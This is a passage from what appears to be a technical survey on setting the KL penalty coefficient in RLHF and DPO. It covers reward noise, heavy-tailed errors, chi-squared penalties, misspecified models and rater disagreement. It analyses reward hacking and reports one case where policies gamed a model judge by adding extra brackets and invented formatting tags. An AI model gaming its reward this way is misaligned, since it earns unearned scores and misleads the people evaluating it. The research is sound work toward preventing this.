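### A sweep in which the smallest β won

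A more recent experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), found no fall in quality as β decreased. It studied creative writing with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt and a judge model picks the better one. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit users' votes, matched 79% of held-out votes.

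The experiments used β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The policy's peak gold Elo rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. On the standard Elo scale, a gap of 765 points corresponds to winning about 99% of comparisons.

This result fits the left side of the hump, where moving further from the reference model still improves quality. It doesn't show where the peak is, because the best β was the smallest one tested. Quality also didn't rise with every decrease in β, since β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01. The run at β = 0.1 later reached about 378, but no KL divergence was recorded at that step. The recorded divergences are smoothed, so they can't support a precise curve of quality against KL.

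The gold rating also misses some of what readers value. In another of these experiments, where the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy had the same opening line. The gold judge may also share the smaller judges' faults, because it came from the same model family and produced the labels they were trained on.

The best stopping point varied even at the same β. With a judge that wrote out its reasoning and β = 0.02, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130, and a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The judge's accuracy on existing stories did not reliably predict the quality of the resulting policy. In a separate test, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

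### Resets with the same optimum and better results

Training for $k$ rounds at β, with the reference model reset after each round, has the same optimum as training for one round at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two also give the same true quality. The experiments used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The task was again to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard.

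The table shows how often the gold model preferred the tuned model's summaries to the reference summaries. The researchers tuned β separately for each method, and resets usually worked best with a much larger β.

| Model | Before tuning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
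| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A direct comparison used β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 with a fixed reference. Five rounds at 0.3 with resets have the same optimum as one round at 0.06. By step 1,200 the two runs had roughly similar proxy rewards, as the algebra predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed β tested matched the resets. Another experiment kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round $i$, which gives every round the same optimum as resetting does. This schedule beat a constant β but still did worse than resetting.

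Within each round, the reward climbs quickly and then levels off. The proposed explanation is that if training continues past that point, the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to its weights barely change the reward. The proxy also became more accurate there at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's own responses. A reset then keeps the policy near this region in the next round, whereas a weaker penalty toward the original model does not. Longer rounds worked better but required more computation.

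Resets did not always do better. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both labeled the comparisons and judged the results. With the smallest of three models, resets scored 17.4% and an ordinary penalty scored 16.9%. With the larger two, resets scored lower, at 27.1% against 27.6% and 49.2% against 52.8%. Resetting the reference in DPO made little difference on the Reddit task. These results show that two procedures with the same optimum can produce models of very different quality, but they don't show that resetting is generally better.

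### A pessimistic reward model without a penalty

The best KL penalty also depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary reward model, sampled 64 responses to each prompt, and found the one with the highest score. They then trained the reward model further to lower that response's score relative to a typical response, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons well.

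They used both reward models to tune a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, and a larger language model judged the results against human-written summaries. The table gives win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference model in parentheses.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

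Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy tuned on the ordinary reward but improved the one tuned on the pessimistic reward. The improved policy was ten times as far from the reference model as its penalized counterpart. Whether a large KL divergence is harmful therefore depends on whether the policy reaches it by exploiting errors in the reward.

But the best result without a penalty was only 0.6 percentage points above ordinary tuning with one. The advantage was larger when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone: the policy without a penalty scored 98.3%, and ordinary tuning scored 91.8%. Pessimism also has a coefficient, which sets how much the reward model lowers the scores of the responses it rates highest. Lowering them more makes the model fit the comparisons less well. Xu and colleagues took the coefficient's value from earlier work, so their method replaces the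 choice of β with a similar choice at an earlier stage.

### Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers

Many developers now train on verifiable rewards, such as whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests. Several have dropped the KL penalty for this training. Xiaomi removed it when training its reasoning model, and *MiMo* (2025) reports that this let the policy improve further without making training unstable. The Allen Institute for AI did the same with its open models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports no overoptimization from it.

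Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 among the models trained without the KL penalty and Kimi K2 among those trained with it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a penalty whose strength developers can set for each domain, down to zero.

DeepSeek's next model used KL divergence in another way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts by reinforcement learning, then training a single student model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten of them. If the weights $w_i$ sum to one, the exact optimum is proportional to $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$, where $\pi_i$ is the $i$th expert. Suppose each expert had reached the closed-form optimum for its own reward $r_i$ and coefficient $\beta_i$, starting from the same reference model. The student's optimum would then be

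$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\beta_i}\,r_i(y)\Big).$$

The power on each reward would depend on both the expert's weight and its KL coefficient. With two equally weighted experts, each reward would have half the power it had in its own expert. Real experts don't fit these assumptions exactly, because each also goes through its own fine-tuning first.

Controlled comparisons suggest that a reliable reward often makes the KL penalty unnecessary. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five sets of mathematics problems with the penalty and 54.0% without it. When Ackermann and colleagues used a program to check answers to grade-school mathematics problems, removing the penalty raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 52.1% and hardly changed that of a 1.5-billion-parameter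 model.

When a 1.5-billion-parameter language model replaced the program as judge, the larger policy reached 55.5% accuracy with the penalty. Without the penalty, its accuracy fell to 1.9%, from 37.5% before training. Policies trained against this judge without a penalty learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge's scores were unsafe to maximize even though it was given the correct answers. Laboratories' success without a penalty on checked answers is therefore weak evidence that the penalty can be dropped when rewards come from human preferences or model judges.

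A KL penalty can also stabilize training without acting as a prior. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.04 prevented the collapse by keeping the policy close to the version that had generated the latest batch of responses. The models were trained from scratch and had no fixed reference model. The penalty limited how fast the policy changed without setting a fixed limit on where it could end up.

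### Why β alone does not determine the outcome

In the Bayesian picture, β helps specify a target distribution. The experiments with resets show that the final model's quality also depends on the path of training, including where training stops and which of the target's features the model has reproduced by then.

The way software implements the KL penalty can even change what the policy is optimized for. The exact KL divergence requires a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate for a sampled response is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is correct on average. But if a program adds this estimate to the loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed, the gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the penalty doesn't systematically pull the policy toward the reference model. *On a few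 pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* describes an estimate with this fault that gave the least reward relative to its KL divergence, whatever the value of β.

A popular alternative, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1 - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$, is also correct on average, but differentiating it in the same way gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. That penalty's optimum is not the Bayesian posterior. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several versions of the penalty at β = 0.1 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and every version with a correct gradient outperformed this one. Ackermann and colleagues also put their penalty in the loss, so the identity between resets and a smaller β may hold only approximately in their runs.

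The path of training also affects variety. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that training often fails to keep correct answers in their original proportions, even though the optimum would keep them. Dymetman cites evidence that models trained on verifiable rewards solve more problems on the first try but fewer when given many tries, sometimes fewer than the model they started from.

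A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer a probability of 30%, another correct answer 10%, and a wrong answer 60%. At the optimum, the first answer stays three times as likely as the second for every β. Now suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Basic policy-gradient training changes each score at a rate of

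$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \text{average reward}\big),$$

so the score of the more common correct answer initially rises three times as fast. Without a penalty, by the time 95% of responses are correct, the first answer is about 11 times as likely as the second. An exact KL penalty would eventually bring the ratio back to three, but a small β does so slowly, and developers may stop training long before then.

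## Which reward errors can one KL coefficient correct?

At the closed-form optimum, changing the KL coefficient β rescales every reward difference by the same factor. β can therefore fully correct an error only if the error exaggerates all reward differences by the same factor. Independent random noise does this on average. Most other errors affect some responses more than others, and a β large enough to reduce them also weakens the influence of accurate rewards on the other responses.

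### Noise that calls for a larger β

Suppose the proxy reward $r$ is the true reward $u$ plus noise. Across the reference model's responses to a prompt, both parts are normally distributed and independent, and the noise averages zero. A high proxy score is then partly luck, so the best estimate of the true reward lies closer to the mean score $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[u\,|\,r] = m + s\,(r-m), \qquad s = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(u)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

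Let β be the coefficient a developer would choose with a perfect reward. A developer who has only the proxy r should instead optimize $\mathbb{E}[u|r]$, the estimate of the true reward u given r, which is linear in r with slope s. The constant terms cancel, so the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{sr/\beta}$, the usual formula with coefficient β/s. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, s = 1/2 and the coefficient doubles.

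For example, let both variances be 1 and β = 1. Tuning on the proxy with coefficient $b$ raises the mean true reward by $1/b$ and moves the policy $1/b^2$ nats from the reference model. At $b = 1$, the policy gains one unit of true reward and moves one nat. With a penalty of one unit per nat, its net gain is zero, so it is no better than the reference model. At $b = 2$, it gains 0.5 units and moves 0.25 nats, for a net gain of 0.25, the most any coefficient can achieve.

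In this model, noise doesn't reduce the true reward at a given coefficient. Because $e^{(u+\text{noise})/b}$ splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the noise, tuning favors truly good responses exactly as strongly as it would without noise. It also favors responses whose noise happens to be high, which adds KL divergence without raising the true reward. The true reward therefore keeps rising as the coefficient falls, whereas researchers have measured it rising and then falling in language models. If moving away from the reference model had no downside, β and β/s would both be zero. The rule fixes only the ratio between the coefficient for a noisy reward and the coefficient for a perfect one, so the reason to penalize departures under a perfect reward must come from elsewhere, such as a wish for variety.

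The rule also assumes that $s$ is the same everywhere. If labelers are reliable on arithmetic and erratic on poetry, the two kinds of prompt need different coefficients. If the reward model already outputs a posterior mean, dividing β by $s$ would apply the shrinkage twice.

### Uncertainty that differs between responses

A reward model may have been trained on thousands of ordinary responses and hardly any unusual ones. Suppose a developer represents what is known about each response's reward as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². To maximize the expected objective, the developer needs only μ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two alternatives to μ, one lower and one higher.

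The lower one comes from robust optimization. An imaginary adversary replaces the distribution $p$ of a response's reward with a worse distribution $q$, at a price of β per nat of change:

$$\min_q\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

For a normal distribution, the adversary's best move is to lower the mean by $d$ and keep the variance the same. This adds a penalty of $\beta d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the total is $\mu - d + \beta d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The total is smallest at $d = \sigma^2/\beta$, where it equals the formula above.

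If every response has the same variance, this correction subtracts the same amount from every reward and leaves the policy unchanged. It depends only on differences in uncertainty between responses, whereas the rule β/s depends on the overall level of uncertainty.

The higher answer follows from the Bayesian account of tuning, in which a response passes a test with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives $e^{\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, which corresponds to an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty raises the effective reward because the exponential is convex. With β = 1, a response with a known reward of −1 passes 37% of the time, while one whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or −2 passes 57% of the time, although their expected rewards are equal. Learning that a response passed is evidence that its uncertain reward was high. But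 a developer who tunes a policy hasn't learned that any particular response passed, so there is little reason to give uncertain responses this bonus when the concern is reward errors.

The uncertain response therefore has an effective reward of −0.57 on the Bayesian account, −1 when maximizing the expected objective, and −1.43 against the adversary. Better data about the noise would not settle which value to use, because the choice depends on how much the developer wants to guard against being wrong.

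Even the robust formula leaves a choice open, because it has two β coefficients. One limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, and the other sets the adversary's penalty. Hahami and colleagues make them equal for simplicity but say they can differ. At the small KL coefficients common in practice, setting them equal has a drastic effect. With β = 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers a response's reward by 6.25.

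The normal formula can also be very inaccurate at small β. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it 0, so the mean is 1.6. At β = 1 the exact robust reward is 1.18, and the normal formula gives a similar 1.24. At β = 0.1 the exact value is 0.16, but the normal formula gives −1.96, far below the lowest score. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% when there are five models. And if all the models learned to reward length, their scores for a long answer will be similar, so the correction will barely lower its reward.

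### The adversary inside the KL penalty

Ordinary KL regularization already protects against some reward errors, whether or not anyone measures uncertainty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, unified several versions of this result. For a single choice of response, it says that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 1.$$

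Here Δ(y) is the amount by which an adversary cuts the reward of response $y$. Under the constraint, the adversary can cut some rewards only by raising others, and can make large cuts only to responses that are rare under the reference model. If a set of responses has total probability $p$ under that model, the adversary can cut all their rewards by at most β log(1/p).

The policy that maximizes the left-hand side is therefore the best one against this adversary. In the earlier example, three responses have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the adversary responds to the optimal policy by changing all three rewards to 0.77, so the policy can't gain by moving probability between responses.

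β can therefore be read as the size of the reward errors that the policy guards against. Suppose strings that fool the reward model make up one millionth of the reference model's output, and its scores for them are 5 units too high. Since log(1,000,000) is about 13.8, β must exceed 0.36 for the adversary's budget to include this error. Every β is optimal against its own adversary, so using the result to choose β requires an estimate of how large the errors are. The result also guarantees only a minimum reward, not an improvement over the reference model, which gets the same 0.77 under the adversary's rewards in the example.

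### Errors with heavy tails

For some reward errors, no KL coefficient is large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies reach any desired proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

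Their policy copies the reference model most of the time and occasionally picks a response with an enormous error. For instance, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and the policy picks such responses with probability $10/t$. The average proxy reward then rises by more than 10 for every $t$ in the table.

| Errors above | Share of the policy's responses | KL from reference (nats) |
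|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, only one in 100,000 responses departs from the reference model's usual output, so average true quality hardly changes. If the errors instead followed a standard normal distribution, the same plan would require a KL divergence of about 5$t$ nats, or 500 nats in the first row.

The closed-form optimum fails here too, because the normalizing sum $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ is infinite at every β. Setting a target KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either, since the harmful policies meet any target. Bounding the reward does solve it, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce another error. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

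They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β falls to zero. The Gaussian example behaves this way.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and scores for random strings of tokens were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search didn't cover every string, but it found nothing like the construction in the proof.

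If the errors have light tails, true quality must fall in practice for some other reason, which Kwa and colleagues think is dependence between error and quality. In one of their examples, true quality is standard normal, and the reward model scores responses perfectly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from the mean. It adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from responses of middling quality, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises average quality far above 1.

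### Correlated proxies and chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare responses much more heavily than KL divergence does. It is defined as

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1,$$

so it averages the probability ratio itself, where KL divergence averages the logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from about 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last.

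Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to derive a penalty from a measurable quantity. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ above zero on the reference model's output. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ in any way. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and maximizing that bound means maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

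where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference model. The more closely the proxy tracks the true reward, the weaker the penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case under the same assumption. To see how it arises, rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's output, and call the rescaled proxy $z$. The true reward is then $\rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,v$, where $v$ is an unknown part that is uncorrelated with $z$. Tuning is sure to raise the first term if it raises $z$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much it can lower the second, which gives

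$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[z]^2}.$$

Dividing by ρ gives the penalty a coefficient of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$. At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.48, close to the 0.44 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. At ρ = 0.3 it is 3.2, while their formula gives 0.95. The terms under the square root also differ, so the coefficients aren't directly interchangeable.

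The bound applies to any policy, including one tuned with an ordinary KL penalty. The next table shows the bound for the three-response example, with gains measured in standard deviations under the reference model.

| KL coefficient β | Proxy gain | χ² | Worst true gain, ρ = 0.5 | Worst true gain, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 3.60 | −0.04 | 1.03 |

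With a correlation of 0.5, β = 1 is the best of the three, and β = 0.5 could leave the policy worse than the reference model. With a correlation of 0.9, β = 0.5 is the best. A developer who knew the correlation could choose a KL coefficient by its worst case, without assuming the noise is normal. But measuring the correlation requires true rewards for a sample of the reference model's responses, and the errors that actually occur may be far less harmful than the worst case.

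Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings, including RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 with no penalty. The chi-squared penalty's 0.13 advantage over KL is smaller than the 0.27 spread between random seeds under the KL penalty. These scores come from the best coefficient in a sweep, so they don't test whether the formula gives the right coefficient.

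In the other settings, where agents act over many steps, the choice of what to penalize mattered as well as the switch to chi-squared divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's choices, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the states that the policy reached prevented this, while penalizing its individual choices did not. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt. Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five environments.

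### Rewards fitted to too few comparisons

Sampling error is also uneven, because a reward model is least accurate on responses that rarely appeared in its training data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) shows that chi-squared divergence from the reference model measures how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If ε is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the reference model's responses, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$.

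Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, modifies DPO by replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. This adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, each with weight β. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty alone lets tuning multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{1/\beta}$, while the combined penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, these limits are 22,026 and 11.

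They illustrate the difference with four responses. A safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. With $n = 100$, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. The data then can't show which of the two is better, and the fitted reward may rank them in the wrong order.

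The table gives the true expected reward of the optimal policy after that mistake. The reference model scores about 0.26.

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared and KL penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The KL penalty does reasonably well near β = 0.22, but at β = 0.05 the policy almost always gives the rare bad response. The combined penalty is much less sensitive to β. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every value of β.

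Their guarantee still requires choosing β. A safe default shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A better value exists, but they say it is unclear how to find it from data because it depends on the unknown true reward. The guarantee also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the reward class contains the true reward. It therefore covers errors that more comparisons would fix, but not those caused by misspecified feedback.

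### A model that cannot express the reward

DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons from labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Its derivation assumes that the policy can give every response any probability, but a language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when no policy in the class corresponds to the true reward, DPO finds the policy whose implied preferences are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often labelers compared it. This result, called a pseudo-true parameter, therefore depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

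In their example, a good response has a reward of 1, the best has 2 and the worst has 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives these responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively, so it can make the good response more likely only by making the best one less likely. The reference model has θ = 0.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the good response and the worst. Labelers prefer the good one 73% of the time, and DPO matches this with θ = 1/β. That raises the probability of the good response and lowers that of the best. The expected true reward falls from 1 to 0.97 at β = 10, 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.85 at β = 1. A larger β makes the drop smaller, but no finite β makes the reward rise. If nearly all comparisons were between the good and the best response, DPO would move θ the other way and raise the reward. Fitting the reward separately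 and then optimizing the policy would also move θ in the direction that raises the reward, because the policy's limits wouldn't affect the fitted reward.

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty keeps them from accounting for the part that it can. Gopalan and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before tuning, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The added numbers might also help by compensating for mislabeled comparisons, so the result doesn't prove that the policy's limits caused DPO's lower accuracy.

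### Raters who want different things

When developers pool comparisons from raters who disagree, the comparisons don't show how strongly each rater feels. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the harm as distortion, which is the highest average utility that any policy could reach within a given KL divergence of the reference model, divided by the tuned policy's average utility. In their model, each rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with reliability κ.

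Some loss is unavoidable. Let κ = 5, and suppose a fifth of raters value one response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining raters value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The response wins half of its comparisons, so it looks no better than the rest, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. The strong preferences of the minority count for too little because a rater's chance of choosing a response can't exceed 100%. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

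$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is about 2.5 at κ = 5.

RLHF can do far worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially in κ. The proof uses three answers, here called excellent, decent and niche. Almost every comparison includes the excellent answer, but the reference model almost never produces it and divides its output between the other two. In an example with κ = 10, most raters value the excellent answer at 1, the decent one at 0.1 and the niche one at 0, while one in 5,000 values the niche answer at 1 and the others at 0.

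The decent answer beats the excellent one in about 2.2 of 10,000 comparisons, and the niche answer beats it in about 2.5, because the rare enthusiasts nearly always choose the niche answer. The fitted reward is therefore about 0.09 higher for the niche answer than for the decent one, even though the niche answer's average utility is 500 times lower. If the policy never produces the excellent answer, tuning at β = 0.02 makes the niche answer about 110 times as likely as the decent one, and average utility falls from 0.05 to about 0.001. A larger β makes this drop smaller, but tuning at any β still shifts probability from the decent answer to the niche one.

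Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, avoids this failure. It seeks a policy that at least ties, on average, with every other policy allowed by the same KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for any such limit, its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level. Because the method compares the available policies only with each other, the excellent answer affects the result only if one of those policies can produce it.

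Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the reference model produces. They analyze RLHF with clipped rewards and let $B$ be an upper bound on the log ratio between the two response distributions. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order $\kappa B$, apart from logarithmic factors. When the compared responses come from the reference model, the distortion is of order $\kappa$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers can therefore prevent the exponential loss by having raters compare the reference model's own responses, but not by choosing a different $\beta$.

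## How could a rule from statistics set the KL coefficient?

The rules from statistics choose η, but developers need to set β. A search of one preprint archive found no paper that uses SafeBayes or coverage calibration to choose a KL coefficient, though it could have missed one. We can still work out what each rule would do to a tuned model, and other published methods set β, or an equivalent, from trusted data.

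### What each rule would set

Applying one of these rules to preference data gives a posterior over rewards, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response. With plenty of comparisons, any fixed power η gives nearly the same μ, and so nearly the same policy, while σ² is proportional to 1/η. The power matters more if the developer guards against reward errors by optimizing μ − σ²/(2β), because a lower η then reduces the rewards of poorly measured responses. But that formula contains β, so the developer has to choose β first.

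| Rule | What it would set | How this affects the policy |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | The power that best predicts a labeler's next choice | Mainly through mean rewards that rest on few comparisons |
| Coverage calibration, bootstrap matching | The power that gives reward intervals the right width | Through σ², if the developer penalizes uncertainty |
| Coarsening | A limit on how many comparisons the data can count as | Through σ², which stops shrinking as data accumulate |
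| PAC-Bayes | The power with the best guarantee on predicting labelers' choices | Through μ and σ² |
| Held-out scoring by trusted judges | β | Directly |

Another limit of SafeBayes is that Wu and Martin search only powers between 0 and 1, which excludes the power of 3 needed when three independent labelers had to agree on each comparison.

Held-out scoring is the easiest statistical rule to apply here. A developer can tune a policy at several values of β, ask trusted judges to score the responses, and keep the value whose responses score highest. An ordinary sweep works the same way but often relies on a judge that nobody has checked.

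### Fifty raters with habits of their own

Suppose 50 raters make 200 comparisons each, and all 10,000 comparisons concern the same reward gap, such as whether bulleted answers are better than plain paragraphs. Each rater leans slightly one way or the other, so any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The sum of one rater's $m$ judgments includes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each 0.05 times as large as a variance. Compared with independent judgments, this multiplies the variance of the average by

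$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 199 \times 0.05 = 10.95,$$

where ρ is the correlation. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. The 10,000 comparisons are worth only 10,000/10.95 ≈ 913 independent ones, and η = 1/10.95 ≈ 0.09 gives the posterior the right width.

If raters are nearly evenly split, the variance of the reward gap is about 4 divided by the number of independent comparisons. The correction raises the variance from 0.0004 to 0.0044, and the standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.066. Without the correction, a nominal 95% interval would have about 45% coverage.

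Collecting more comparisons from the same 50 raters barely helps. If each made 2,000, the total of 100,000 would be worth 991 independent comparisons, and no number from these raters could be worth more than 50/0.05 = 1,000. Spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over 100 raters would make them worth 1,681.

Coverage calibration can find the right power if its bootstrap resamples whole raters rather than single comparisons. SafeBayes would probably keep the power near 1, as in the normal example.

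Using a single power for all the data can seriously distort rewards for rare responses. Suppose the data also include 100 comparisons involving an unusual format, two from each rater. Their design effect is only 1.05, so the variance of that format's reward should be about 0.042, but applying the power of 0.09 would raise it to 0.44. With the formula μ − σ²/(2β) and β = 0.1, the deduction from the reward would be 2.2 instead of 0.21. Tuning at that β would then make the unusual format about 400 million times less likely, relative to other responses, than it should be. A developer who penalizes uncertainty would therefore need separate powers for different parts of the data.

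Correcting for dependence doesn't remove a bias that all raters share. The correlation within raters measures how much they differ from one another, so a habit they all share doesn't contribute to it. For the raters who favor long answers, the estimated reward gap after 10,000 comparisons at η = 0.09 is still 12 standard deviations from the correct value of zero.

### Sweeping β without retraining

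A sweep normally requires a new training run for each value of β. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduced a method called DeRa that avoids most of this cost. It uses the fact that the optimal policies at all values of β are mixtures of the reference model and any one tuned model:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y)^{\lambda}.$$

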